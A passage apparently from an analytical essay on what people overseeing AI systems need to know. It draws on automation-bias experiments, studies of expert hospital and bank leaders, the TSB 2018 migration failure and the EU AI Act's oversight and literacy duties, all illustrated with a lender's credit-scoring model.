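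*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses "synergy" to mean that people and a system together do better than either alone. The participants in this experiment did not achieve that. The people in Fernandes and colleagues' first study didn't either, scoring 13.0 on average when ChatGPT alone scored 13.7. If the lender's officers overrode scores in the same way, their review would make lending decisions less accurate overall. The review might still be worthwhile if the errors they caught were much more costly than the ones they introduced, but the head of lending would need figures on both.

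These experiments are also a poor test of statistical skill, because participants judged one output at a time. A statistician has little advantage over a loan officer in judging a single credit score, but a large one in judging whether a rise in defaults across thousands of loans could be chance. Weak evidence from single outputs therefore doesn't show that the skill is useless to an owner.

### Knowing where a particular system fails

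General warnings make people suspicious of everything. Information about a particular system's weaknesses could make them suspicious in the right places.

The benefit can be large if errors cluster. Suppose again that 50 of the lender's 1,000 applications have seriously wrong scores, and that 30 of them belong to the 100 self-employed applicants. Officers who know this can check those 100 files by hand and see 30 of the wrong scores, compared with about five if they checked 100 files at random.

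Chiang and Yin tested a closely related question in 2021. According to Puppart and Aru, over-reliance fell significantly after participants read a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Participants learned from the warning when the system was likely to fail, which they would not learn from a general account of how AI works.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more precise signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their randomised trial, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average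 of results from three language models of different families.

The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost to flawed advice in the 2025 trial, though the comparison is inexact because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues tested the two kinds of information together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light probably helped more, because ChatGPT's overall accuracy gives a doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

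The result supports independent checks at least as much as it supports knowledge. A doctor could benefit from the traffic light without understanding language models, as long as she noticed the warning and looked at the case again. An owner has to do much the same under process-based oversight. But the light could be green when all the models make the same mistake, and they may be less likely to share a planted error than an ordinary one.

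People who oversee AI also ask for information about its weaknesses. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses and using that knowledge to look for points it had wrongly awarded.

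The participants all knew the subject they were marking, but they wanted a better idea of what the system could do and how it reached its marks. Faas and colleagues recorded their opinions of each approach but did not measure whether it caught more errors.

System-specific knowledge is often easy to pass on. The validator can tell the officers in one sentence that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but finding that out may take him weeks, access to the lender's past loans and considerable statistical skill. The knowledge also goes out of date, since the vendor's next update might fix the problem with self-employed applicants and create one with recent immigrants. Even an accurate warning can mislead, because officers might check the other 900 files less carefully, and those contain the remaining 20 wrong scores.

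### From loan officers to the head of lending

Nearly all of these participants did the work of an overseer: they judged one output, usually within minutes, and went on to the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this real-time oversight and distinguishes it from systemic oversight, in which people watch results over days or weeks and may recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. The head of lending's decision about whether to keep the model running is mostly systemic oversight.

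Her task differs from a radiologist's, so technical knowledge could be more or less valuable to her. She works from figures about thousands of loans, so statistical skill should help her more than it would help someone reading a single scan. But she can take a week over a decision and ask the validator what the figures mean, while most of the participants had to rely on what they already knew. The advice she has to resist also comes mainly from people, and someone who trusts a computer too readily may not trust a vendor's salesperson as readily.

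The effect sizes do not apply even to her loan officers. Researchers made between a quarter and a half of the advice in these experiments wrong to get enough errors to count. A lender would probably notice a model that failed so often. If a model were wrong once in 50 applications, officers might become less attentive than the participants were, or the few errors might be so glaring that officers would catch most of them.

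The experiments still help the head of lending decide how far to rely on her officers as a safeguard. If the vendor tells her that trained staff will catch any wrong scores, she has good reason to doubt it, because experienced radiologists missed many errors, and so did doctors with 20 hours of AI training. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release about the mammography study, Dratsch suggests displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. He and his colleagues did not test these remedies, so she should not assume they work without trying them on her own staff.

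The distinction between suspicion and discernment probably applies to owners too. If the head of lending attends an AI course and then suspends twice as many models, her board cannot tell from the number alone whether she has become better at telling faulty models from sound ones. It would have to check both the models she suspended and the ones she left running.

The results also affect who can fairly be blamed. If most trained people in the same position would have accepted a wrong output, the fact that a loan officer accepted it is poor evidence that he was careless. This fits Green's view that the people who deploy a system can be more responsible than the staff who work with it.

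These experiments provide much less support for the strict position that the owner herself must be technically fluent. To test it, researchers would have to give accountable owners the same monthly reports and advisers, train only some of them, and compare which systems the two groups stopped. They would also have to question the owners afterwards, because an owner whose training did not change her decisions might still explain them better to her board.

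## What do other fields and past failures show?

Researchers have compared hospital and bank leaders who know the trade with those who do not. These studies are the closest evidence on whether knowledge helps people who run a whole organisation or system. They cover many organisations but include little detail about how anyone made a decision. Investigators of a single failure can trace who knew what, and when.

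### Doctors who run hospitals

Few American hospitals have a doctor in charge. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, cites a count of 235 out of 6,500. To find out whether the best hospitals are different, she used the 2009 US News and World Report rankings to list the top 100 hospitals in each of three specialties, namely cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment. She then traced each chief executive's career by hand, counting anyone with a medical degree as a physician.

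Physicians led 33 of the top 50 cancer hospitals and 18 of the next 50. The physician-led cancer hospitals had an average quality score of 31.6 out of 100, compared with 23.6 for the others. Across the three specialties, hospitals with a physician as chief executive scored 8 to 9 points higher on average, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The number of beds made no difference to this result.

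Goodall calls this an association. Doctors may make hospitals better, but the best hospitals may also be more likely to look for doctors, and doctors may prefer to lead the best hospitals. She still finds the pattern interesting because top hospitals have the widest choice of candidates and more often choose a physician. For the cancer hospitals, the chief executive's background accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. Part of each score came from a survey that asked specialists which hospitals they rated highly, so a well-known doctor at the top might raise a hospital's score without improving its care.

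Later studies found a weaker or more mixed pattern. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance revisited* (Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann, 2020) compared 370 German hospitals. Those led by physicians had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients, while those led by people with business or economics degrees had better results for hip and knee surgery and, less certainly, better finances. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals With Physician vs Nonphysician Chief Executive Officers* draws on a database of 6,162 hospitals, 383 of which had a physician in charge. Patients were slightly more willing to recommend those hospitals, but the correlation was only 0.08, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation.

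Goodall suggests that expert leaders have a deep, intuitive knowledge of their organisation's core business, and others she cites think that staff find them more credible. The lender's core business is credit, so its head of lending is the equivalent of the physician. At most, the hospital studies support giving her, rather than a general manager, responsibility for the credit model. They offer no evidence on whether she also needs to understand statistics.

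Experts may also favour their own profession. Pilny and Roesel (2020), in *Are Doctors Better Health Ministers?*, studied the health ministers of Germany's federal states from 1955 to 2017. These ministers decide where hospitals go, how many beds they have and how much they can invest. When a doctor held the post, hospital capacity and funding rose and hospitals hired more doctors. But the number of patients treated changed little, so hospital productivity grew more slowly.

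Pilny and Roesel have better evidence of cause and effect than Goodall because they compared states before and after a doctor took office with states that had no such change. Earlier productivity did not predict whether a state would appoint a doctor. They conclude that the medical profession benefited most from these appointments. If the lender made a data scientist the accountable owner of its credit model, the board might ask whether he would be as willing to switch off a model as to request a better one.

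### Financial experts on boards

Company directors have a job closer to an accountable owner's. They question the people who run the business day to day, and they can stop a plan. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to disclose whether their audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, included a financial expert.

Some research supports the thinking behind that rule. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, a 2010 draft paper by Minton, Taillard and Williamson, cites two 2005 studies. In the first, Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with more financial expertise on their boards had fewer restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Fewer restatements probably mean fewer mistakes, although they could also mean that companies admitted to fewer. In the second, Dionne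 and Triki found that directors with financial knowledge improved how firms hedged their risks.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks did slightly better than others while times were good and clearly worse once the crisis began. This is nearly the opposite of what many commentators suggested when they blamed the crisis partly on bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying.

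The 2010 draft, whose figures may differ from those in the final article, covers between 193 and 322 banks a year from 2003 to 2008. They are commercial banks, savings institutions and a few investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. On average, about a quarter of the independent directors were financial experts, and more than a fifth of the banks had none. During the crisis, the average bank's shares lost 40% of their value. A share of experts one standard deviation higher was associated with a further loss of about 5%.

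That result faded when Minton and colleagues accounted for each bank's property lending, reliance on deposits and holdings of mortgage-backed securities, but it remained among the larger half of the banks. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses, but they had not lent more against property. The experts may therefore have had more influence on how the banks financed themselves than on what they lent against.

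Minton and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A bank that already wanted to take more risk might have appointed financial experts, and it might have done even worse without them. The researchers looked for signs that powerful chief executives had chosen experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy, and found none.

Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, studied the same crisis using director data from the same database and reached the opposite conclusion.

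| | Minton and colleagues (2010 draft) | Fernandes and Fich |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Between 193 and 322 US institutions a year, 2003 to 2008 | 398 US banks |
| Measure of expertise | Share of independent directors with a background in finance, including accountants and business professors | Average years that outside directors had worked in the financial sector or served on boards there |
| Share returns in the crisis, for one standard deviation more expertise | About 5% lower | About 4 percentage points higher |
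| Government bailouts | No link with the chance of receiving one | No significant link with the chance of receiving one, but smaller amounts |

Fernandes and Fich also found that 4.7% of the banks with less experienced directors failed, compared with 1% of the others. In their sample, that was roughly nine failures against two, so different outcomes at a few banks could have changed the result.

The two teams chose different banks and controlled for different factors, but their results may differ mainly because they measured expertise differently. A professor of accounting who has never worked in a bank counts as an expert under the first measure but adds nothing to the second. A director who has sat on bank boards for 20 years may have lived through an earlier crisis. If that explains the difference, experience of a crisis protected banks more than financial training did. Neither team tested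 this or measured whether directors could explain the securities their banks had bought.

A German study is closer to the first result. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) examined 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

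### How expertise can have both effects

In a 2011 summary of their work, Minton, Taillard and Williamson offered two explanations for their result. Experts may be more comfortable with complicated investments because they understand them. They may also see more clearly that risk can benefit shareholders, to whom directors owe a duty.

To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a bank has £5 million of its shareholders' money and £95 million of government-insured deposits. A safe investment would earn £1 million for certain. A risky one has an equal chance of gaining £10 million or losing £15 million. If the risky investment fails, the shareholders lose their £5 million and the government covers the other £10 million.

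| | If the risk pays off | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +£10m | −£5m | +£2.5m |
| Government insurer | 0 | −£10m | −£5m |
| Both together | +£10m | −£15m | −£2.5m |

The risky investment is worse overall than the safe one but better for shareholders. A director who could not follow the proposal might vote against it out of caution. An expert would use her understanding to vote for it if she served only the shareholders, or to argue against it if she cared about the bank's survival.

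Expertise makes people better at pursuing whatever aim they have. It should help directors check accounts for errors, since nearly everyone wants those errors found, but it can also help directors take more risk when they decide how much to take. This is why Sterz and colleagues list fitting intentions as a separate requirement for effective oversight.

The same could happen at the lender. If the head of lending's bonus depends on how many loans she makes, a course in statistics might teach her which figures would persuade the board to keep the model running. She could cite the stability index of 0.03, knowing that it doesn't measure missed payments and that none of the directors would notice. Her knowledge would protect the lender better if the lender changed her bonus or had the validator report to the board separately.

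None of these studies measured how leaders handled a particular warning. For that, a well-documented failure is more useful.

### TSB's computer migration

Before the 2018 computer failure at TSB, a British bank, managers had to decide whether to switch on a complex system that a supplier had built and few of them could inspect. The failure did not involve AI, but the decision was much like an AI owner's. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, argued in 2026 that earlier cases about computer migrations partly apply to AI. It reads those cases as requiring boards and senior managers to understand what a tool depends on and to look carefully at how staff test and approve it. The firm adds that the comparison is incomplete because AI tools increasingly make decisions themselves.

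TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, built the new platform and were to run it. They relied on 85 other suppliers.

TSB moved its customers' records over a weekend in April 2018. The records arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch systems. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal until December. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined it another £18.9 million.

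The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Both TSB and Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the regulators' findings. The regulators also wrote with hindsight, which can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Even so, their notices describe several decisions in enough detail to examine what was missing from each.

### The test that TSB cut back

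Around the end of February 2018, TSB cut back the test that would have shown whether its digital services worked with both of its data centres running at once. The Financial Conduct Authority found that the decision did not go through the committee that should have made it. TSB regarded the matter as "a purely technical decision" and considered the risk that the test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of leaving the test out.

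The test would probably have revealed a fault in how TSB had set up parts of the data centres, which later cut customers off from internet and mobile banking. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May, quoted by Tech Monitor, concluded that TSB could not have found such problems before the launch because it tested only one data centre. IBM, which TSB called in during the crisis, wrote in an early report that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*.

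A simple shortage of technical skill can't easily explain this. Whoever cut back the test must have known what it was, since TSB discussed what the test might disrupt. Nobody asked what faults might go unnoticed without it. A technically fluent owner would probably have thought to ask, and a non-technical owner could have asked too, but neither could question a decision that never reached them.

A better procedure might have helped. TSB already had a committee for such decisions, but it needed a rule that staff could not avoid by calling a decision technical. For example, the testing software could have prevented staff from marking a test as complete or cancelled until the committee had signed a note stating what the test was meant to find. At the lender, the same rule would stop an analyst from quietly dropping the check on self-employed applicants because the data had arrived late.

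TSB also changed who vouched for the tests. Originally, the head of each business area was to confirm that testing had shown the platform met that area's requirements for things like speed and capacity. In February 2018, TSB decided that the business heads would still sign off their requirements but would rely on the technology department to confirm which requirements it had tested. The Financial Conduct Authority found no sign that anyone had explicitly told the board about the change.

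### The supplier's letter

Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and he had an unusually good background for the job because he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015. If technical fluency and knowledge of the supplier were enough, he should have been hard to mislead.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, SABIS wrote to him on 5 April 2018 about whether the platform was ready. SABIS said that some tests were not finished, but that it felt "comfortable" that they would give no cause for concern. It also mentioned written confirmations from three of its four most important suppliers, which it had requested only the day before. TSB did not receive copies at the time. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the confirmations listed tasks or tests still to do.

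Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or further formal confirmation from the suppliers. On 17 April, he signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared for the migration. Most of the relevant paragraph repeated what SABIS expected to have done by then, and it ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was in an online archive of evidence but not in the board's papers.

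Abarca had reasons to ask for more. In October 2017, a report to the board had warned that TSB could not see all the risks in SABIS's supply chain, and SABIS had acknowledged the problem. TSB had also moved a few services to the new platform early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had run into trouble. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after those problems. It concluded that he had relied too heavily on the letter and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. It did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest.

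The questions he needed to ask were not very technical: which tests were still unfinished, what the results of the others were, and whether anyone at SABIS had checked its suppliers' assurances or just passed them on. A careful reader with no computing background could have noticed that much of the letter was about what SABIS expected to happen.

His expertise might even have made him less likely to ask. Someone who has run a supplier may trust its staff and fill gaps in a letter with his own idea of how they work. The regulator did not say this about Abarca, but it did find that TSB as a whole had relied on SABIS too much because the two companies belonged to the same group. At most, the case shows that technical expertise does not guarantee scepticism. One case cannot show that someone with less expertise would have done better, and such a person might not have known which unfinished tests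 mattered.

Abarca lacked assurance, meaning evidence from someone who was in a position to know and had no reason to please him. SABIS had a stake in the migration going ahead, and presumably so did the suppliers it asked. Goldman's advice about experts implies that four confirmations add little if each comes from a company vouching for its own work and nobody checks them. An independent tester with access to the results could have reported on 17 April which tests had passed.

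TSB had procedures for gathering evidence. Managers had to answer the questions in each box of a 20-box grid and support their answers with documents. The risk department and internal auditors each gave an opinion on the migration, and outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. The memo that recommended going ahead was 972 pages long. It included identical signed statements from the heads of the business areas, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

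This is much like the ritual checking that Michael Power criticised. TSB's process was far more elaborate than most companies could afford, yet TSB still accepted a forecast as evidence. A defender of process-based oversight can fairly reply that a good process would have required completed test results instead of a signed expectation. But someone still had to read the letter and notice that it contained only a forecast.

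### The board's decision to go ahead

TSB's directors had their own chances to stop the migration. The bank first planned to migrate in November 2017, but in September it decided that it would not be ready and needed a new plan. The regulators credit Abarca with a leading part in the postponement. Nine days after that decision, before the new plan existed, TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

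Some of the evidence against the new timetable took only arithmetic to understand. In September 2017, a consultancy firm calculated how long TSB would need to finish one large group of tests if it kept passing them at the same rate. The full set would take 33 weeks, until May 2018, and a reduced set of 38,848 would take 23 weeks, until the end of February. The plan that went to the board in October had 39,278 tests, with nearly all of them due to be finished by the end of December. That was slightly more tests than in the consultants' reduced set, with a later start and an earlier finish.

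The plan assumed that testing would speed up, and the consultants had accepted that it might. But the plan did not explain why its assumptions were reasonable, and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the board had not challenged the plan enough. By January 2018, testing was late again.

The plan also contained 15 principles to reduce the risk, including a separate round of testing to check that late changes had not broken anything that used to work. On 10 April, eight days before the final decision, managers told the board that they had departed from three of the principles and had not done that separate round, but that other activities had included some of the same checks. The board did not specifically challenge the missing round, but asked managers for an overall assessment that the testing was "appropriate and reasonable".

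The directors were asking the people who wanted to go ahead whether that was reasonable. BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* quotes the Slaughter and May review, which accepted that the board had asked "a number of pertinent questions" but found that it should have raised further "common sense" challenges. The bank's chairman said that the board disagreed with some of the review's findings, according to *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019).

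TSB had a lot to lose by stopping the migration. Sabadell had told investors in February that it would happen on 21 April. TSB had also learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed. Two days after the 10 April meeting, TSB gave Lloyds formal notice and lost the option of running a copy of the old system. Once the customers' data had moved, TSB could not realistically go back to the old system.

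These pressures do not prove that the directors were knowingly reckless. TSB had already postponed the migration once, and it maintained throughout that it would not migrate until it was ready. It told the regulator it would not have gone ahead if it had thought a failure on this scale was possible. But its directors knew that some safeguards were missing and accepted this without finding out what those safeguards would have shown.

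A director with a software background might have understood better why the missing round of tests mattered, but otherwise this decision had less to do with technical knowledge than the first two. A stricter process could have made the principles binding, so that breaking one automatically delayed the migration until someone outside the project agreed to continue. TSB treated them as guidance and abandoned them one by one under pressure. The board could have waived a binding rule too, but it would have had to do so openly and explain why.

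The head of lending's power to stop a model is much less useful if the lender has nothing to fall back on. If the lender dismisses its credit analysts and cancels its old scorecard on the day the new model goes live, switching the model off will mean lending to nobody. Before she approves the model, she should settle how the lender would manage without it. TSB's written guides for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours, and its practice exercises assumed that staff would solve any problem within days.

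### Knowledge, assurance and willingness to act

The decisions at TSB went wrong for different reasons, although the reasons overlap.

| What was missing | At TSB | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody identified the risk of not testing both data centres together | Someone who understood the test and had to explain its purpose to the committee |
| Assurance | Abarca passed on SABIS's expectations without evidence that the work was complete | Test results from someone independent of SABIS |
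| Willingness to act | The board knew that safeguards were missing and let the migration go ahead | A binding rule for delay, and a decision-maker with less to lose from one |

To tell these apart, one can imagine supplying what was missing and ask whether the decision would have changed. If someone had told TSB's committee plainly that customers might lose online banking because of a fault that only this test would find, the committee might well have kept the test. If Abarca had seen a list of unfinished work on 17 April, he might have refused to sign. If the board would have gone ahead even after seeing that list, neither training nor better evidence would have solved its problem.

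Other failures fit the same distinction. The hospitals in Obermeyer and colleagues' study seem mainly to have lacked knowledge of how a cost target could mislead them. Clinicians who see a sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time lack assurance about its overall accuracy, and medical skill can't make up for that. At Three Mile Island, managers knew about the recurring trouble with the plant's filters but did not act on it.

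Blame tends not to match technical difficulty. An owner who accepted a supplier's letter without asking what it was based on has a weak excuse, as Abarca found. An owner who understood a warning and ignored it has almost no excuse, even if anyone could have understood the warning.

The lender therefore needs to find out what would stop its head of lending from acting, and then decide how to prepare her. If she does not realise that the stability index leaves out payments, the lender should teach her this. If she knows this but has only the vendor's word that the scores are sound, the lender should pay for an independent test. If she has the test results and still keeps the model on because stopping it would make her miss her lending target, more training might only give her better arguments for keeping it on. The lender would have to change her target or give someone else the power to stop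 the model.

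## What does EU law require the human overseer to know?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, partly determines what an EU lender's staff should know. It sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring. The Act divides this work between the provider (here, the vendor) and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (here, the lender).

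### What the vendor has to make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

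| What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | An officer knows that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her to read the payslip before she accepts a high score |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the score estimates the risk of default within twelve months, not over the whole loan |
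| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can approve an applicant whom the model scored badly |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the scoring, and applications then go to staff |

The article requires the vendor to enable overseers to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not require the vendor to make sure that they do them. A vendor might therefore argue that a paragraph in the manual about automation bias is enough.

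Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the article this way. They reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that this requirement would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the warnings worked. The text gives them some support, but it requires only a design that people *can* oversee effectively. On that wording, the vendor would probably be in breach if no ordinary loan officer could understand its warning, but not if one officer ignored a clear one.

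Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the lender decides how many files an officer must finish in a day, which also affects how readily she accepts a score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers, such as the lender, should have a matching duty for the causes they control. That interpretation is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

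### What the lender has to arrange

*Article 26* (European Commission) sets out the deployer's duties, and its second paragraph requires the lender to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because the overseers must actually have the competence. But the article does not define what is necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading it together with Article 14, so that overseers would need enough competence to do the five things in the table.

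Article 26 also leaves the lender free to organise its own staff. If it assigns oversight only to loan officers, none of the overseers is likely to notice that defaults in the safest score band have doubled. To detect that kind of anomaly, the lender would also have to give an analyst or the head of lending an oversight role. The competence requirement would then apply to that person too.

Naming the people responsible is not enough to meet the requirement. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* (IAPP), an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is sufficient. A chart can show who has authority, but it is poor evidence of competence or training.

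Article 26(5) comes closest to the accountable owner's decision. The lender must monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the vendor and the authorities. Losses on bad loans would probably not trigger this duty, but scores that disadvantage an ethnic group might.

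That duty falls on the lender as an organisation. The Act does not specify who decides whether there is "reason to consider" that a risk exists, or what that person has to understand. If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with that law, so a bank has to look to financial regulation for much of the answer.

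### What the articles leave out

Neither article requires an overseer to understand drift or training data. A loan officer has to know that the scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants, since that is a limitation of the system, but she does not have to know that the vendor trained the model on too few of them. She might notice drift as "unexpected performance" and could report it without knowing the term "drift". Article 26 also requires the lender to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. These are the data the lender feeds into the model, not the past loans on which the vendor trained it.

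The articles also set no qualification, test or minimum hours of training. Article 14 comes closest to setting a standard for individual overseers in its rule on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example from camera images). At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But the article does not define competence, and the two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

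The Act also does not require the overseer to be the accountable owner, or require the lender to have a single accountable owner. A lender could comply by training its loan officers well, without involving the head of lending.

Some of the competence overseers need is not technical. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But with such small numbers, one more invitation would have made the rates equal, and the overseer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind her anyway, and she has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more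 on context. A data scientist with no legal training might do this worse than an experienced personnel manager.

A regulator would also struggle to prove that an overseer did not know enough. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and a regulator can seldom tell from one wrong decision whether the bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could read the training material and check the time stamps on decisions. If a loan officer approved 60 files in an hour, the time stamps would be better evidence of poor oversight than any single bad loan.

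A system on the Annex III list can also fall outside these duties if its provider decides that it is not high-risk, for instance because it does not replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, a system meant only to support people's decisions may end up steering those decisions. If the provider's assessment is wrong, the people using the system lose the protection of Article 14 when they may need it.

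### The softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 is broader than the other two because it applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition describes general knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of a particular system.

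Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the article from 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

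Lawmakers explain the change in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). Companies had told them that a strict duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The lawmakers also cite data indicating that the duty added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails has less to learn than a bank that scores borrowers. They add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. That is a weak reason to soften the duty, because the firms that need it are those that don't already treat literacy as a priority.

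The argument for the stricter version is that it better protects the people whom AI systems affect. *AI literacy questions and answers* (European Commission), which concerns the old text, explains that Article 4 helped to protect them indirectly by making sure that organisations applied the rest of the Act effectively. A duty to support learning protects them less, since the lender could meet it with a course from which nobody learned anything.

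The Commission had proposed a larger change in November 2025, which would have replaced the mandatory duty, according to *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* (Digital Watch). AI Campus, a learning platform with an interest in the matter, welcomed the decision to adjust the article rather than remove it (*EU AI Act*, 2026).

The practical loss may be small. The old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts, and the Commission had advised that it did not require organisations to measure what employees knew. The experiments on automation bias also give little reason to expect a general course to make loan officers much better at catching wrong scores. More importantly, the amendment did not change the wording of Article 26(2). The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy applies only to Article 4, so a lender could not use it to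 excuse an incompetent overseer of a high-risk system.

It is less clear whether Article 4 covers the head of lending. The text refers to "staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems". *AI literacy* (Bundesnetzagentur), by a German regulator, describes the people covered as those who operate or use AI systems on an organisation's behalf. The head of lending decides whether the lender keeps the model but may never look at a score. The lender would be unwise to leave her out of the training, but a course could satisfy Article 4 without teaching her what a stability index measures.

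The amending regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, the rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, so the lender already has a duty to support its staff's general AI literacy, but the Act will not require competent overseers for its credit model until December 2027.

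### Human review under data-protection law

The lender already has to comply with Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main law on personal data. The article restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as the refusal of a loan can. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene.

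A company cannot avoid the rule by just having somebody click "approve". In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human involvement has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. As Laux and Ruschemeier describe the judgment, a loan decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the automated score, even when a bank employee has real power to depart from that score. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. They also think SCHUFA's system is probably not an "AI system" as the Act defines it. A lender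 with a similarly simple scorecard might therefore fall under the GDPR rule but not the AI Act.

At the lender, the result would depend on what the loan officers do. If they refuse nearly everyone with a low score and never look at the rest of the file, their authority to approve makes little difference. An officer who knows lending and what the score leaves out, such as a job the applicant started last month, can review a refusal properly without knowing how to detect drift. But Article 22 covers individual decisions, so it does little to help the head of lending decide whether to keep the model.

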